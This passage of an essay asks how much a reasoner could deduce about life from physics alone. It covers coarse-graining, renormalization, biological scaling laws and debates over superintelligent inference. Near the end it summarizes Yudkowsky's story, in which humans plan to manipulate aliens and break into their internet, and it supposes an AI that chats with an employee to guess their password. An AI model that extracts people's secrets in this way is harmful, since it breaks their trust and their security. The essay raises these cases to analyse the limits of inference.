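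So no machine we have reason to expect could replay the history of life atom by atom, though the laws of physics do not quite forbid it. Lloyd (2002) calculates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the matter in the observable universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations on about 10^90 bits since the big bang. The replay would need only a tiny fraction of that.

But the replay uses approximate forces between atoms, such as those from a learned potential. If an ordinary computer stored the exact quantum state instead, a few hundred particles would fill Lloyd's 10^90 bits, because the storage needed grows exponentially with the number of particles, as Kohn described.

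A completed replay of evolution would produce a biosphere, but not necessarily ours, because the laws of physics do not determine which mutations happen or which asteroids hit. To learn how often creatures like us evolve, the reasoner would have to run many replays. Each replay takes 2 × 10^72 operations, so 10^120 operations are enough for about 10^48 replays. If intelligence arises on only one planet in 10^1000, almost certainly none of those replays would produce it.

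### Cheaper replays

A simulation that tracks less detail takes less computation, but someone has to know which details to leave out. Thornburg and colleagues could ignore individual atoms because biochemists had already measured how fast the cell's reactions go. A reasoner without those measurements could calculate each rate once from the atoms and then use it for every cell. If each of the 7,200 reactions required simulating 100,000 atoms for a millisecond of simulated time, the total would be about 7 × 10^20 updates, which is negligible beside 10^72.

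Evolution makes this harder because it keeps producing new proteins, each of which may need new calculations. The reasoner would also have to be sure that none of the details it left out about the atoms affect what happens later. For example, a replay that kept only the average composition of the DNA would have missed the single-letter change in ARHGAP11B.

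## When can microscopic detail be left out?

A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, and recording their positions and velocities would take six numbers per molecule. An engineer who wants to know whether a tank will burst needs only three numbers for the air inside: its volume, temperature and number of molecules. The gas law that relates these to the pressure is an effective theory, which is a theory that predicts well at one scale without tracking what happens at smaller ones.

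A reasoner with an effective theory of living things might not have to simulate evolution atom by atom, but it would need to know which details it could safely leave out.

### Levels with their own laws

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, give an exact condition for leaving detail out. One of their examples is the Ehrenfest model, in which each of *n* gas molecules is in the left or right half of a container. At every step we pick a molecule at random and, with probability *q*, move it to the other half. If *z* molecules are on the left, that number changes with these probabilities:

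falls by one: *qz*/*n*

rises by one: *q*(*n* − *z*)/*n*

Neither probability depends on which molecules are on the left. Forty molecules can be arranged in 2^40 (about a trillion) ways, but to predict how many will be on the left, we need only the number there now, which has 41 possible values.

Other variables work less well. Suppose we record only whether more than 20 of the 40 molecules are on the left. With 21 on the left, this could stop being true at the next step, but with 35 it will stay true for at least the next 14 steps. Knowing the exact number would therefore improve our predictions.

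A higher level is informationally closed if its own history predicts its future as well as the full microscopic history would. This is true of the number of molecules on the left, but not of the yes-or-no variable. Rosas and colleagues prove that an informationally closed level is also causally closed, meaning that we can control its future as well as possible by setting only the large-scale variables. A real gas is only approximately closed. Just after someone opens a valve, the pressure differs from place to place, so a single figure for it is no longer enough to predict what the gas will do.

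They compare closed levels to software. When a computer adds two numbers, the answer depends on the numbers and not on the exact state of the electrons in its transistors. Fodor made a similar point about economic laws, which hold whether money consists of coins or shells. Microscopic detail can also be left out for a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which each neuron is on or off and the connections store several patterns. To predict how closely the network will resemble each stored pattern, we only need to know how closely it resembles them now.

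If a brain had a closed level like this, a reasoner could predict its thoughts without tracking its molecules. But brains are far more complicated than Hopfield networks, and Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to apply to data from large systems.

### Looking at magnets from further away

Renormalization is a way to find out which details matter at larger scales. Kenneth Wilson developed the modern version in the early 1970s. One example is a large grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. Neighbours have less energy when they point the same way, and heat makes them flip at random. The method has four steps.

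1. Divide the grid into blocks of three by three, and replace each block with one magnet that points the way most of its nine magnets do.
2. Shrink the new grid until its magnets are as close together as the old ones were.
3. Work out what forces between the new magnets would produce the same patterns.
4. Repeat.

The arithmetic is easiest for a single row of magnets, where we can drop every second one. Suppose neighbours have a correlation of 0.9, which means that they match 95 percent of the time. Each remaining magnet was originally two places from the next, so the correlation between them is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Repeating the step gives 0.66, 0.43, 0.19, 0.03 and 0.001. After enough steps, the remaining magnets seem not to affect one another, however strong the original forces were. This is why a single row can't become a permanent magnet at any temperature above absolute zero.

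On a flat grid, the blocks become more aligned at each step below a critical temperature and less aligned above it. Exactly at the critical temperature, the grid looks much the same at every scale.

A small departure from the critical temperature doubles each time the width of the blocks doubles, so a difference of 0.01 percent grows to about 10 percent after ten doublings. Physicists call a parameter relevant if it grows as the blocks get wider and irrelevant if it shrinks. A parameter that shrinks to a quarter of its size at each doubling is less than a millionth of its original size after ten. A weak extra force between more distant magnets is irrelevant, apart from its effect on the critical temperature.

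Renormalization explains why very different materials behave alike near their critical points. As we heat liquid carbon dioxide in a sealed container with its vapour, the liquid and the gas become more similar, and at 31 °C the difference in their densities disappears. For water this happens at 374 °C. Just below the critical temperature *T*_c, the difference in density follows the same law in both substances:

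difference ∝ (*T*_c − *T*)^0.326

Getting eight times closer to the critical temperature therefore roughly halves the difference. The same law describes the strength of some magnets and the difference in composition between certain pairs of liquids that separate when cold and mix when warm. Machta, Chachra and colleagues point out in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013) that one simple model of magnets describes the large-scale fluctuations in all these systems. The forces between the molecules differ from system to system, but these differences matter less as the blocks grow.

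A reasoner could calculate the critical exponent, 0.326, from a model of magnets and apply it to water without knowing much about water molecules. It could not calculate water's critical temperature, 374 °C, this way, because that temperature depends on molecular details that don't affect the exponent.

### Why most parameters hardly matter

We can simplify a system by describing its state with fewer variables, as in the Ehrenfest model. *Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes this from compressing the parameters, the fixed numbers in a system's laws. Many models have dozens of parameters, but their large-scale behaviour depends on only a few combinations of them.

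In an example from Machta and colleagues, particles move along a line. At each step, a particle can stay put or hop up to three places left or right, so the model has seven parameters, one for the probability of each move. After one step, we can measure all seven equally well by looking at where the particles are. After many steps, the result depends almost entirely on three combinations of these parameters: how fast the number of particles grows, how fast they drift to one side and how fast they spread out.

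Suppose a particle on a line has seven possible moves at each step: it can stay put or hop one, two or three places in either direction. One type of particle makes all seven moves equally often, while another never hops exactly two places but makes the other five moves equally often. The average squared length of a hop is 4 for both. We could easily tell the two types apart after one step, but after 100 steps both have typically moved about 20 places from the start, and their positions form nearly the same bell-shaped curve.

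Machta and colleagues also simulated a 64 by 64 grid of magnets with 13 parameters. As they looked at fewer and fewer of the magnets, two combinations of parameters, corresponding to the temperature and an external magnetic field, remained important while the others became less important. They report a similar pattern in models of radioactive decay, a neural network and chemical signalling in cells, although nobody has a systematic way to coarse-grain many such models. Some combinations matter so little that measuring them would take about 10 billion times as much data as measuring the most important one.

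A reasoner modelling a cell might therefore get many of its reaction rates badly wrong and still predict its overall behaviour, as long as the few important combinations of rates were right. But the reasoner would first need to know which reactions happen in the cell.

### Coarse-graining irreducible automata

Wolfram's automata look like a much harder case, because he argued that we can find out what many of them will do only by running them. Israeli and Goldenfeld replied in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) that physicists seldom need to predict every detail. They tried to coarse-grain all 256 of Wolfram's elementary automata.

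They divided each row into blocks of *N* cells and gave every block a single colour. Call this conversion *P*, the original automaton *A* and the coarse-grained one *B*. The coarse-graining works if, for every possible starting row,

*P*(*A*^*N*(row)) = *B*(*P*(row))

Running the original automaton for *N* steps and then converting the blocks must give the same result as converting the blocks first and then running the new automaton for one step.

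Some microscopic detail can be left out of Rule 146. This rule makes a new cell black if the three cells above it are all black, or if only the left one or only the right one is. The patterns look random, but a run of three black cells can appear only below a run of five, which requires a run of seven above it, which in turn requires a run of nine. Suppose we divide the row into blocks of three and count a block as black only if all its cells are. Three steps later, a block will be black exactly when it and both its neighbours are black now. The blocks therefore follow Rule 128, under which black regions shrink steadily from both ends, so we can predict when large black regions will disappear without tracking the random-looking detail around them.

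Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of them with left and right swapped, black and white swapped, or both. They did not know whether these rules cannot be coarse-grained or whether finding a coarse-graining would take more computing power than they had.

Rule 110 was one of the 240, which matters because it is universal. Israeli and Goldenfeld gave a fuller account in their 2006 paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. They reduced the 64 possible blocks of six cells to 63 colours by merging two blocks whose difference has no lasting effect. With blocks of 12 cells, they eliminated 1,131 of the 4,096 possibilities. These versions leave out only irrelevant detail, so they are as complex as Rule 110.

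Israeli and Goldenfeld also turned Rule 110 into Rule 0, which makes every cell white. They counted a block of five cells as black only when it has the sequence white, black, white, black, white. Rule 110 never produces this sequence, so every block is white from the next step onwards. The prediction is correct, but they called it trivial, and we learn from it only that one pattern will never appear after the starting row.

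In *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems*, Sornette (2008) uses their work to argue that irreducibility does not hamper physics, since physicists ask only for approximate answers. He writes that Rule 110 became "a much simpler predictable system". This overstates the result, because the simple version leaves out everything that makes Rule 110 interesting.

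The work shows a gap in Wolfram's argument. Even if nobody can predict every cell of an automaton without running it, some of its large-scale features may be easy to predict. But the features we care about may not be among them. Wolfram had already accepted that irreducible systems contain pockets of reducibility. Rule 146 is a more interesting success than Rule 110, but nobody has proved that Rule 146 is irreducible.

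### Searching for the right variables

Each of the 2^*N* possible blocks of *N* cells can count as black or white, so there are 2^(2^*N*) ways to assign the blocks colours. For blocks of seven cells, that is about 3.4 × 10^38. Testing a thousand of these a second would take about 10^28 years.

*An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) describes a program that avoids most of this work. It colours one possible block at a time and abandons a set of choices as soon as those choices break the consistency condition. On a laptop, the program searched every pair of elementary rules with blocks of up to seven cells and found 56 new coarse-grainings. The number of comparisons could depend heavily on the order of the choices. For one pair of rules, two versions of the program needed 1,353,000 and 241,000 comparisons, but a lucky first choice reduced this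 to 60.

The program used only the rules, so this kind of search doesn't require observing the system. However, it found no coarse-graining for 16 of the rules, and nobody knows how to prove that a rule has none at any block size. Magiera and Dzwinel (2014), in *A Novel Algorithm for Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata*, report that the proportion of elementary rules with a coarse-grained version rises strongly as the blocks get larger, but larger blocks take longer to search.

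The number of groupings grows even faster if we allow more than two groups. An Ehrenfest model with only five molecules has 32 arrangements, and there are about 10^26 ways to sort them into groups.

Symmetry can make the search for details to leave out much shorter. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, 2025) proves that if a change to a system leaves its laws of motion the same, we can often ignore the differences the change makes. In the Ehrenfest model, swapping two molecules doesn't affect the probabilities, so we can ignore which molecule is which and just count how many are in each container. Rosas also tested a Hopfield network of 400 neurons that stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. Variables based on the symmetries, such as which letter was present regardless of its orientation, predicted their own values 250 steps later much better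 than arbitrary groupings of the same size.

A reasoner without a laboratory could look for symmetries in the laws of physics. These symmetries would probably help less with a cell than with a gas, because a cell contains thousands of different molecules in particular places.

In some cases, renormalization gives no answer even though it is the right method. *Uncomputably Complex Renormalisation Group Flows* (Watson, Onorati and Cubitt, 2021) applies it to the artificial material whose spectral gap no program can always determine. A computer can carry out each step efficiently, but no program can always work out where the steps lead, even from exact starting values. Two almost identical versions of the material can stay close together for an uncomputable number of steps and then suddenly separate. Both this result and the original one about the gap require an infinite grid.

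### Measured constants and copied accidents

Most effective theories contain numbers that depend on the details they leave out. The equations of fluid flow have the same form for water and olive oil, and a reasoner could derive that form from the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. But the equations contain the fluid's density and viscosity, which depend on its molecules. Engineers usually measure these because accurate calculations are difficult, even with machine-learned models of the forces between atoms. With a better model, a reasoner could calculate the viscosity of a small volume of water once and use it for a whole ocean.

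Living things are harder to coarse-grain because cells copy some of their smallest details. A change to one letter of the gene for part of haemoglobin can cause sickle-cell disease, and all the body's cells inherit the change. Predicting what a genome does would therefore require keeping most of the sequence that matters.

Some parts of evolution can still be simplified. Population geneticists predict how common a gene variant will be in the next generation from how common it is now and how much it helps its carriers reproduce. They can use the same approach to calculate how often a useful mutation dies out by chance. They do not need to know which individuals carry the variant or what the gene does, but they do need to know how much it helps. To work that out from physics, a reasoner would need to know what the mutation does to an animal and how that animal lives.

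## Which features of living things does physics fix whatever their history?

Some facts about how animals live do not depend on their genes or ancestry. Gravity pulls on every land animal, and oxygen spreads through the wet tissue of each at much the same speed. A reasoner could work out many of the consequences without simulating evolution.

### Area and volume

If an animal becomes ten times as long, wide and thick, its weight grows 1,000 times, but the cross-sections of its bones grow only 100 times. *On Being the Right Size* (Haldane, 1928) applies this to a giant sixty feet tall, whose bones would carry ten times the usual load on every square inch. A human thigh bone breaks under about ten times a person's weight, so the giant would break his legs with every step. A gazelle that evolved to be very large would need short, thick legs like a rhinoceros's, or some other change of shape.

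Small animals have more surface area for their weight than large ones, so air slows their fall more. Haldane wrote that a mouse can drop down a thousand-yard mine shaft onto soft ground and walk away, while a horse splashes. Small animals also carry more water for their weight when wet, because water clings to their surface, so a wet fly has to lift many times its own weight in water.

An animal's surface also limits its oxygen supply. Ilker, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Approaches to Metabolic Scaling in Living Systems*, estimate that oxygen diffuses only about a quarter of a millimetre into tissue before the cells use it up. Thicker animals usually need something like blood or air tubes to carry oxygen inwards. The estimate relies on a measured average rate of oxygen use, which a reasoner without a laboratory would have to calculate.

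Insects take in air through tiny tubes, and Haldane argued that slow diffusion in these tubes is why hardly any insects are much more than half an inch thick. About 300 million years ago, when the air probably contained more oxygen, some relatives of dragonflies had wingspans of about 70 centimetres. If oxygen explains their size, the limit on insect size depends partly on how much oxygen earlier organisms had released.

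### How tall can a land animal be?

In 1980 the physicist William Press tried to estimate the size of a human being from the fundamental constants. *The Height of a Giraffe* (Page, 2007) lists Press's three requirements and works through a simplified version of his calculation.

1. We are made of complicated molecules. Our planet must be cool enough for them to hold together, but warm enough for them to react. In Page's version, breaking a bond takes an energy *E* of about 0.64 electronvolts.
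2. We breathe an atmosphere that is not hydrogen and helium. The planet's gravity must be weak enough to let these light gases escape, but strong enough to keep heavier ones. This gives a radius of about 9,000 kilometres and a surface gravity *g* of 6.8 metres per second squared. The Earth's values are about 6,400 and 9.8.
3. We are as large as we can be without breaking when we fall over.

Suppose a body of height *L* consists of atoms of width *a*, each with the mass *m* of a proton. It contains about (*L*/*a*)³ atoms, so falling over releases an energy of about *mgL* × (*L*/*a*)³. To snap the body in two, the fall must break the bonds across a surface of about (*L*/*a*)² atoms, which takes *E* × (*L*/*a*)². Setting the two energies equal gives

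*L*² = *Ea*/(*mg*)

The result is 2.2 centimetres. Press included some numerical factors that Page leaves out, and got 2.6 centimetres.

A person 1.7 metres tall is about 65 times as large as that, and John Barrow and Frank Tipler commented that the estimate suited pond skaters better than people. Press had already recognised the problem and explained that he had treated the body as brittle. Our long-chain molecules spread the force of a fall through a much larger volume, so breaking us takes at least 10,000 times as much energy. Since *L* grows as the square root of the energy, this correction makes *L* about 100 times larger.

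Page replaced the requirement about falling with a different one, that the animal is the tallest that can run without overheating. The power needed to run grows as height to the power 3.5, but the heat that the body can lose by conduction grows only in proportion to height. These become equal at

*H* = *a* × *γ*^0.3 ≈ 3.6 metres

where *γ*, about 10^36, is the ratio of the electrical to the gravitational force between two protons. The tallest giraffe on record was 5.88 metres tall.

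### Choosing the assumptions

Page's estimate is very close, but only because errors in the calculation happen to cancel, and Page already knew how tall giraffes are. The full calculation gives 2.44 metres. Page got 3.6 metres by dropping a factor of 0.69, partly because the simpler formula "actually works even better empirically". The calculation also uses a temperature of about 7,400 kelvin, which is hotter than the surface of the sun, and gives the animal a mass 14 to 42 times that of the heaviest elephants.

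Page also tried replacing the measured constants with values from theoretical arguments, which gave a giraffe height of 125 metres. A later version of the calculation, in *Anthropic Estimates for Many Parameters of Physics and Astronomy* (2017), comes within about 11 percent of the height of the tallest giraffe on record. Agreement this close is luck, because such calculations ignore many factors of two.

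Choosing a different limit changes the maximum height much more. Brandon Carter had suggested a limit based on the energies available to large biological molecules, for example in pumping blood. That limit allows animals about 3.2 kilometres tall, whereas Press and Page got maximum heights of 2.6 centimetres and 3.6 metres from the same physics.

A reasoner who had never seen an animal could work out which limit matters by calculating each one and taking the lowest, since all the limits apply at once. It would need accurate values for the strength of tissue and the flow of heat, which it could get from chemistry if it knew what the tissue was made of.

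The answer would still be only a maximum size, and most land animals are far smaller than giraffes. Press assumed that humans are as large as possible to carry their large brains, but this assumption comes from observing humans, not from the laws of physics. He also accepted that his estimate could not distinguish a human from an elephant.

### Kleiber's law

Max Kleiber reported in 1932 that the energy birds and mammals use at rest rises with their mass to the power of 0.74, based on 13 data points ranging from a dove to a steer. He later rounded this exponent to 3/4, partly because that was easier to calculate on a slide rule. An older theory predicted an exponent of 2/3, on the assumption that animals produce heat in proportion to the surface area through which they lose it. For an animal 10,000 times as heavy as another, Kleiber's law predicts 1,000 times the energy use, while the surface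 theory predicts about 460 times.

In 1997 Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist derived the 3/4 from the branching of blood vessels.

1. Capillaries, the smallest vessels, are about the same size in all mammals. An animal's energy use is therefore proportional to its number of capillaries, *N*.
2. When a large vessel branches, the total cross-section stays the same, which wastes the least energy when blood flows in pulses.
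3. The vessels have to reach every part of the body. If a vessel splits into *n* branches, it must be *n*^(1/3) times as long as each branch, so the largest vessel is *N*^(1/3) times as long as a capillary.
4. In a large animal most of the blood is in the large vessels, so its volume grows as *N* × *N*^(1/3), or *N*^(4/3).
5. Blood volume is proportional to body mass. Mass therefore grows as *N*^(4/3), and energy use grows as mass to the power 3/4.

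The measurements do not fit this derivation well. Blood flows smoothly in small vessels, so the second step fails there. The theory therefore predicts an exponent above 3/4 for small mammals, but Ilker and colleagues find 0.66 for mammals under 10 kilograms. Marchesi (2026), in *The Dynamic Origin of Kleiber's Law and the Generalized Metabolic Scaling Theorem*, argues that the 1997 derivation fails on its own assumptions and derives 3/4 from pulse waves in the large arteries. But Marchesi's theory predicts about 0.9 for small mammals, which is also too high.

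There may be no single exponent relating energy use to body mass. Ilker and colleagues report 0.73 for mammals, 0.66 for birds and 0.8 for cold-blooded animals. From bacteria to whales, energy use is roughly proportional to mass, which means an exponent near 1. Even among mammals, the data plotted in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) scatter widely around both the 2/3 and the 3/4 line.

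One species of flatworm follows the 3/4 law almost perfectly, although flatworms have no blood vessels. Larger worms store more fat and sugar in each cell, which adds mass without using much energy.

Hindsight is a serious problem here because theorists knew which number they needed. At least four other theories arrive at 3/4 or close to it. Thomas McMahon, for example, derived it in 1973 from how thick a body must be to avoid buckling under its own weight. If Kleiber had popularised 2/3 instead, the surface theory might have passed for a successful derivation. It is safer to conclude only that a large mammal uses less energy per kilogram than a small one.

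### Swimming and sensing at small scales

The physics of very small organisms depends less on such choices. In *Life at low Reynolds number* (1977), the physicist Edward Purcell considered how microbes swim. The Reynolds number compares a swimmer's inertia with the viscosity of the fluid. For a bacterium in water it is about 0.00003, so a bacterium that stops swimming coasts for less than the width of an atom.

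A scallop swims by opening its shell slowly and closing it quickly. This would not work for a microbe, because when viscosity dominates, the distance moved depends only on the sequence of shapes, not on their speed, so closing the shell would exactly undo the effect of opening it. According to The Scientist's *Mollusk Mockup*, Purcell concluded that bacteria have to rotate their flagella, the thin filaments that drive them.

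Biologists had already discovered that flagella rotate, but the scallop theorem doesn't depend on this. A reasoner could prove it for any small swimmer in water without first thinking of bacteria. The theorem allows several ways to swim, including rotating a flagellum and bending a tail as sperm do. It can fail in fluids whose viscosity changes with the speed of movement. In 2014 Tian Qiu and colleagues built a tiny artificial scallop that swims in such fluids.

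Also in 1977, Howard Berg and Purcell calculated how accurately a cell can measure the concentration of a chemical around it. Molecules reach the cell at random, so if it counts *n* of them, its typical error is a fraction 1/√*n* of the total. In a time *t*, a cell of radius *a* can count roughly

*n* = *Dact*

molecules, where *c* is their concentration and *D* measures how fast they diffuse. For a cell one micrometre in radius and a typical small molecule at a billionth of a mole per litre, *n* is about 600 after one second, and the error is about 4 percent. To halve the error, the cell has to count for four times as long.

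They also found that a cell needs surprisingly few receptors. About 3,000 receptors, each a nanometre in radius, cover less than a thousandth of this cell's surface but catch half as many molecules as a completely covered surface would. This leaves room for receptors for many other chemicals.

Light sets a similar limit, because no eye can detect less than one photon. In 1942 Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne found that people could see flashes so faint that the eye absorbed only about 5 to 14 photons. These were spread over about 500 rod cells, so hardly any rod could have received two. A single photon must therefore be enough to trigger a rod. A reasoner could calculate this limit but would not know that any animal had reached it.

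The wavelength of light also limits how finely an eye can divide an image. Haldane pointed out that a mouse's light-sensitive cells are not much smaller than ours, so its small eye has far fewer of them. He concluded that a mouse could not distinguish one human face from another at six feet.

### Does physics make all life similar?

The astrobiologist Charles Cockell argues in *The Equations of Life* (2018) that physics severely limits the forms life can take, from its use of carbon and water to the shapes of animals. He expects life on other planets to resemble ours in many ways, although details such as the patterns on butterflies' wings can vary almost without limit.

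Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar features, is evidence that physics fixes some features whatever their history. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs all evolved streamlined bodies, which reduce drag. But all three inherited backbones from a common ancestor, so their similarities are not entirely due to physics. Squid are streamlined too, but they swim fast by squirting water instead of beating a tail. Someone reasoning from physics could therefore predict streamlining with more confidence than a beating tail.

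Arnoldi, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *A universal thermal performance curve arises in biology and ecology*, propose a regularity that would apply even more widely. As the temperature rises, activities such as running and growth speed up until they reach an optimum, then decline steeply. The chemical reactions behind them speed up exponentially, but eventually something else, such as damage to proteins, slows the activity down. If this second effect changes gradually enough, we can treat it as a straight line near the optimum. Performance, as a fraction of its maximum, is then

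*y* = e^*x* (1 − *x*), where *x* = (*T* − *T*_opt)/(*T*_c − *T*_opt)

Here *T*_opt is the temperature at which performance peaks and *T*_c is the temperature at which it falls to zero. An animal whose performance peaks at 30 °C and falls to zero at 40 °C should reach about 74 percent of its maximum at 20 °C.

Arnoldi and colleagues fitted the curve to about 30,000 measurements from 2,710 experiments on organisms from bacteria to vertebrates. The derivation gives only the shape of the curve, and they estimated the maximum, the best temperature and the range separately for each experiment. Trinity College Dublin's announcement, *What goes up must come down*, therefore overstates the result when it describes the curve as one that "shackles evolution".

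Even the shape may not be universal. Arroyo, Kempes and colleagues, who have a competing theory, object in *Explaining the universality of biological thermal responses* (2026) that some responses are symmetrical or lean the other way. Most of the data came from *No universal mathematical model for thermal performance curves* (Kontopoulos, Sentis and colleagues, 2024), whose title states the opposite conclusion, that no model is universal.

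### What the constraints leave open

Gravity limits how thin an animal's legs can be, but not how many it has. Insects walk on six, spiders on eight and horses on four. *Acanthostega*, an early four-limbed animal that lived about 365 million years ago, had eight digits on each front limb. Our five fingers on each hand may be a chance outcome that later evolution preserved. If people count in tens because they have ten fingers, our number system may be a result of the same accident.

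Physics fixes even less about language. The size of the throat and mouth affects the pitch of a voice, but deaf communities have developed full languages that use no sound. People speak or sign about 7,000 languages, and nothing about water explains why English speakers call it "water" and French speakers call it "eau".

Physics partly explains some customs. People in the Arctic have to keep warm, so a reasoner working from physics could predict that they would wear clothes or heat their homes, but not what they would wear to a wedding. It could also predict that drivers in any one country would keep to the same side of the road to avoid collisions, but not that they drive on the left in Britain and on the right in France.

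## Could a superintelligence find a shortcut?

Physics seems to leave languages and customs undetermined, but a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any person, might work out more than we can by finding regularities that nobody has noticed. Yudkowsky made the best-known case for this in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008).

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to change, one each second, becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. After a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits. They notice that the bits form groups of 32 and that the sequence nearly repeats every 512 groups, so they lay it out as a grid. One theory is that the grid is a projection of objects in five-dimensional space. Ten years later a second grid arrives, in which some objects have moved slightly, and physicists begin to work out the laws of another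 universe. They predict the fifth grid almost perfectly.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple", though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

The people in the story also rely on evidence, rather than physics alone, to learn about the aliens who sent the message. Thousands of years later, the grids show creatures that move things with tentacles and make signs, apparently to teach humans the word "rock". Evolutionary psychologists guess that the aliens evolved asexually, and start to plan how to manipulate them, only after seeing this. Later the humans get into the aliens' internet and read their physics papers. All this takes half a billion years on Earth but three days for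 the aliens. The story is therefore about how far a fast, clever reasoner could get with a little evidence, rather than with none.

### The limit on learning from evidence

Yudkowsky compares his characters with Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in the 1960s. The method treats every possible explanation of some data as a computer program that prints the data. A program *L* bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−*L*), so each extra bit halves the weight. We discard the programs that contradict the data and predict what comes next by taking a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

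Suppose the data so far are 010101. One program prints 01 forever, and another prints 010101 followed by endless zeros. If the second program is 20 bits longer, its prediction gets about a millionth of the weight, so we expect the alternation to continue.

On average, each new bit of data can eliminate at most half of the remaining weight. In principle, a few thousand bits could therefore be enough to pick out the laws of physics, and an uncompressed 640-by-480-pixel webcam picture has more than 7 million. Yudkowsky is right that people fall far short of this limit.

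But no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. Some programs run for a very long time before they print anything, and others never do. To add up the weights of all the programs that fit the data, we would have to know which ones will eventually print it, which would require solving the halting problem. A computer can get estimates that approach the right answer by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but it can't calculate how close they are.

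Limiting the search to short programs makes it finite but still far too large. Lloyd estimates that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations. Even if testing a program took only one operation, a search that began at the big bang would have covered only programs of up to about 400 bits. The measured constants of the Standard Model alone take about 830 bits to write down. So a real reasoner has to guess which theories are worth trying, as physicists do.

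The reasoner also has to find the observer. If it has guessed the right laws and wants to check them against a picture from a webcam, it must find a webcam in the universe that those laws describe. In Yudkowsky's version of this step, a reasoner with infinite computing power simulates every simple universe and looks for an Earth where the stars flicker in the right order.

The webcam's address is fairly short. About 330 bits are enough to specify any cubic metre of the observable universe at any second since the big bang. But to find out what is there, the reasoner has to calculate the history that led up to it. If that history involved chance, the reasoner must also specify how the chance events turned out.

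Readers who discussed the apple claim online pointed out that the rules linking the laws to the picture may need many more bits than the laws themselves. A reasoner that prefers short programs might then choose the wrong laws because they make the picture easier to explain. For example, a program that draws an apple and moves it down the screen for three frames could easily be shorter than any program that simulates a universe, because it doesn't need a planet, evolution or a camera.

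### Can a falling apple reveal gravity?

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal argues that the webcam frames do not contain the right evidence. According to Newton, all masses attract one another, but a webcam cannot detect the attraction between two apples. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, the force is about 3 × 10^-12 newtons, several billion times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. Over three frames, at 30 frames a second, it would move each apple by less than a thousandth of the width of an atom.

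The frames would show the apples speeding up as they fall, but many explanations would fit that. The ground might pull on everything equally, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an object outside the picture with about 10^25 times the mass of anything in it, and titotal thinks a reasoner who prefers simple theories would rank that explanation low.

Physicists settled such questions with experiments that isolated one variable at a time. To measure the gravitational attraction between two balls, Henry Cavendish needed a ball of about 160 kilograms, a delicately balanced rod and an enclosure that kept out draughts.

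Three frames are too few even to show that the acceleration is constant. Any three positions fit some constant acceleration exactly, just as any two points lie on some straight line, so the fourth frame provides the first test. Later frames add less and less. As titotal points out, we could have predicted almost everything in frame 2,001 from the first 2,000.

Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. For a slow object near the Earth's surface, their predictions differ by roughly one part in a billion. Astronomers found the difference in Mercury's orbit, which drifts from Newton's prediction by about a hundredth of a degree per century, and in the bending of starlight near the sun, seen during an eclipse.

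This is a convincing case that nobody could establish general relativity from three frames. Yudkowsky claimed only that a superintelligence would have thought of the theory, and the spaceship explanation gives that claim some support. Einstein began work on general relativity in 1907 with the idea that someone in a closed room cannot tell whether the room is standing on a planet or accelerating through space. A mind that knew enough geometry might get from that idea to the full theory, but many other theories would fit the frames equally well.

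Several readers replied that the apple's appearance carries far more data than its fall. Its shading shows its round shape and the direction of the light, and drops of water on its skin bend the light. A reasoner who worked out the laws of light might go on to derive relativity, as Einstein did in 1905. The apple's existence is evidence too, because apples need stable atoms and complicated molecules, which Newton's mechanics cannot explain. Since somebody built the camera, the true laws must also allow camera builders to evolve.

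In reply to such suggestions, titotal noted that a webcam records only three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue light, which is much less than a full spectrum. A picture may also come from a world with different laws. The apple and the grass in titotal's essay were computer graphics, and the programs that drew them contained neither theory of gravity. (One reader objected that somebody had modelled them on real apples and grass.)

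A reasoner trying to derive human beings would learn more from the camera than from the apple. The camera records red, green and blue because human eyes have three types of colour receptor, so a reasoner could infer that number from a single picture. The people in Yudkowsky's story make the same kind of inference when they notice that each group of 32 bits has four parts and guess that the aliens see four basic colours, although later evidence casts doubt on this. However, learning the number of our receptors from a picture would count as a measurement of us.

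### Facts that leave no trace

Yudkowsky accepts that no one can learn about a fact from evidence uncorrelated with it. In a later essay, the physicist who criticised the apple claim imagined an AI that chats with an employee for a week and then gets one guess at the employee's password. From the chat, the AI could probably work out the employee's age, education and native language, which would make some passwords more likely than others. But suppose the password is the name of the employee's first cat, and a stranger named the cat before the family adopted it. The chat would then contain almost no evidence of the name, however cleverly the AI analysed it.

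The AI could still try a common cat's name as a password. One reader recalled trying to guess about ten passwords and getting two right at the first attempt. But guessing this way requires having observed many other people. An AI that had only the laws of physics would not know that people keep cats or name them.

### Are the problems too hard for any mind?

The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, gave another reason to doubt that a superintelligence would be much more capable than people. Chemists today get trillions of times more computing power for their money than they did in the 1950s, but calculating the behaviour of molecules is still hard because the work grows steeply with the size of the molecule. Naam thinks designing minds is probably similar. He wrote that if the difficulty grows as the square of the intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the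 team that built it could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself.

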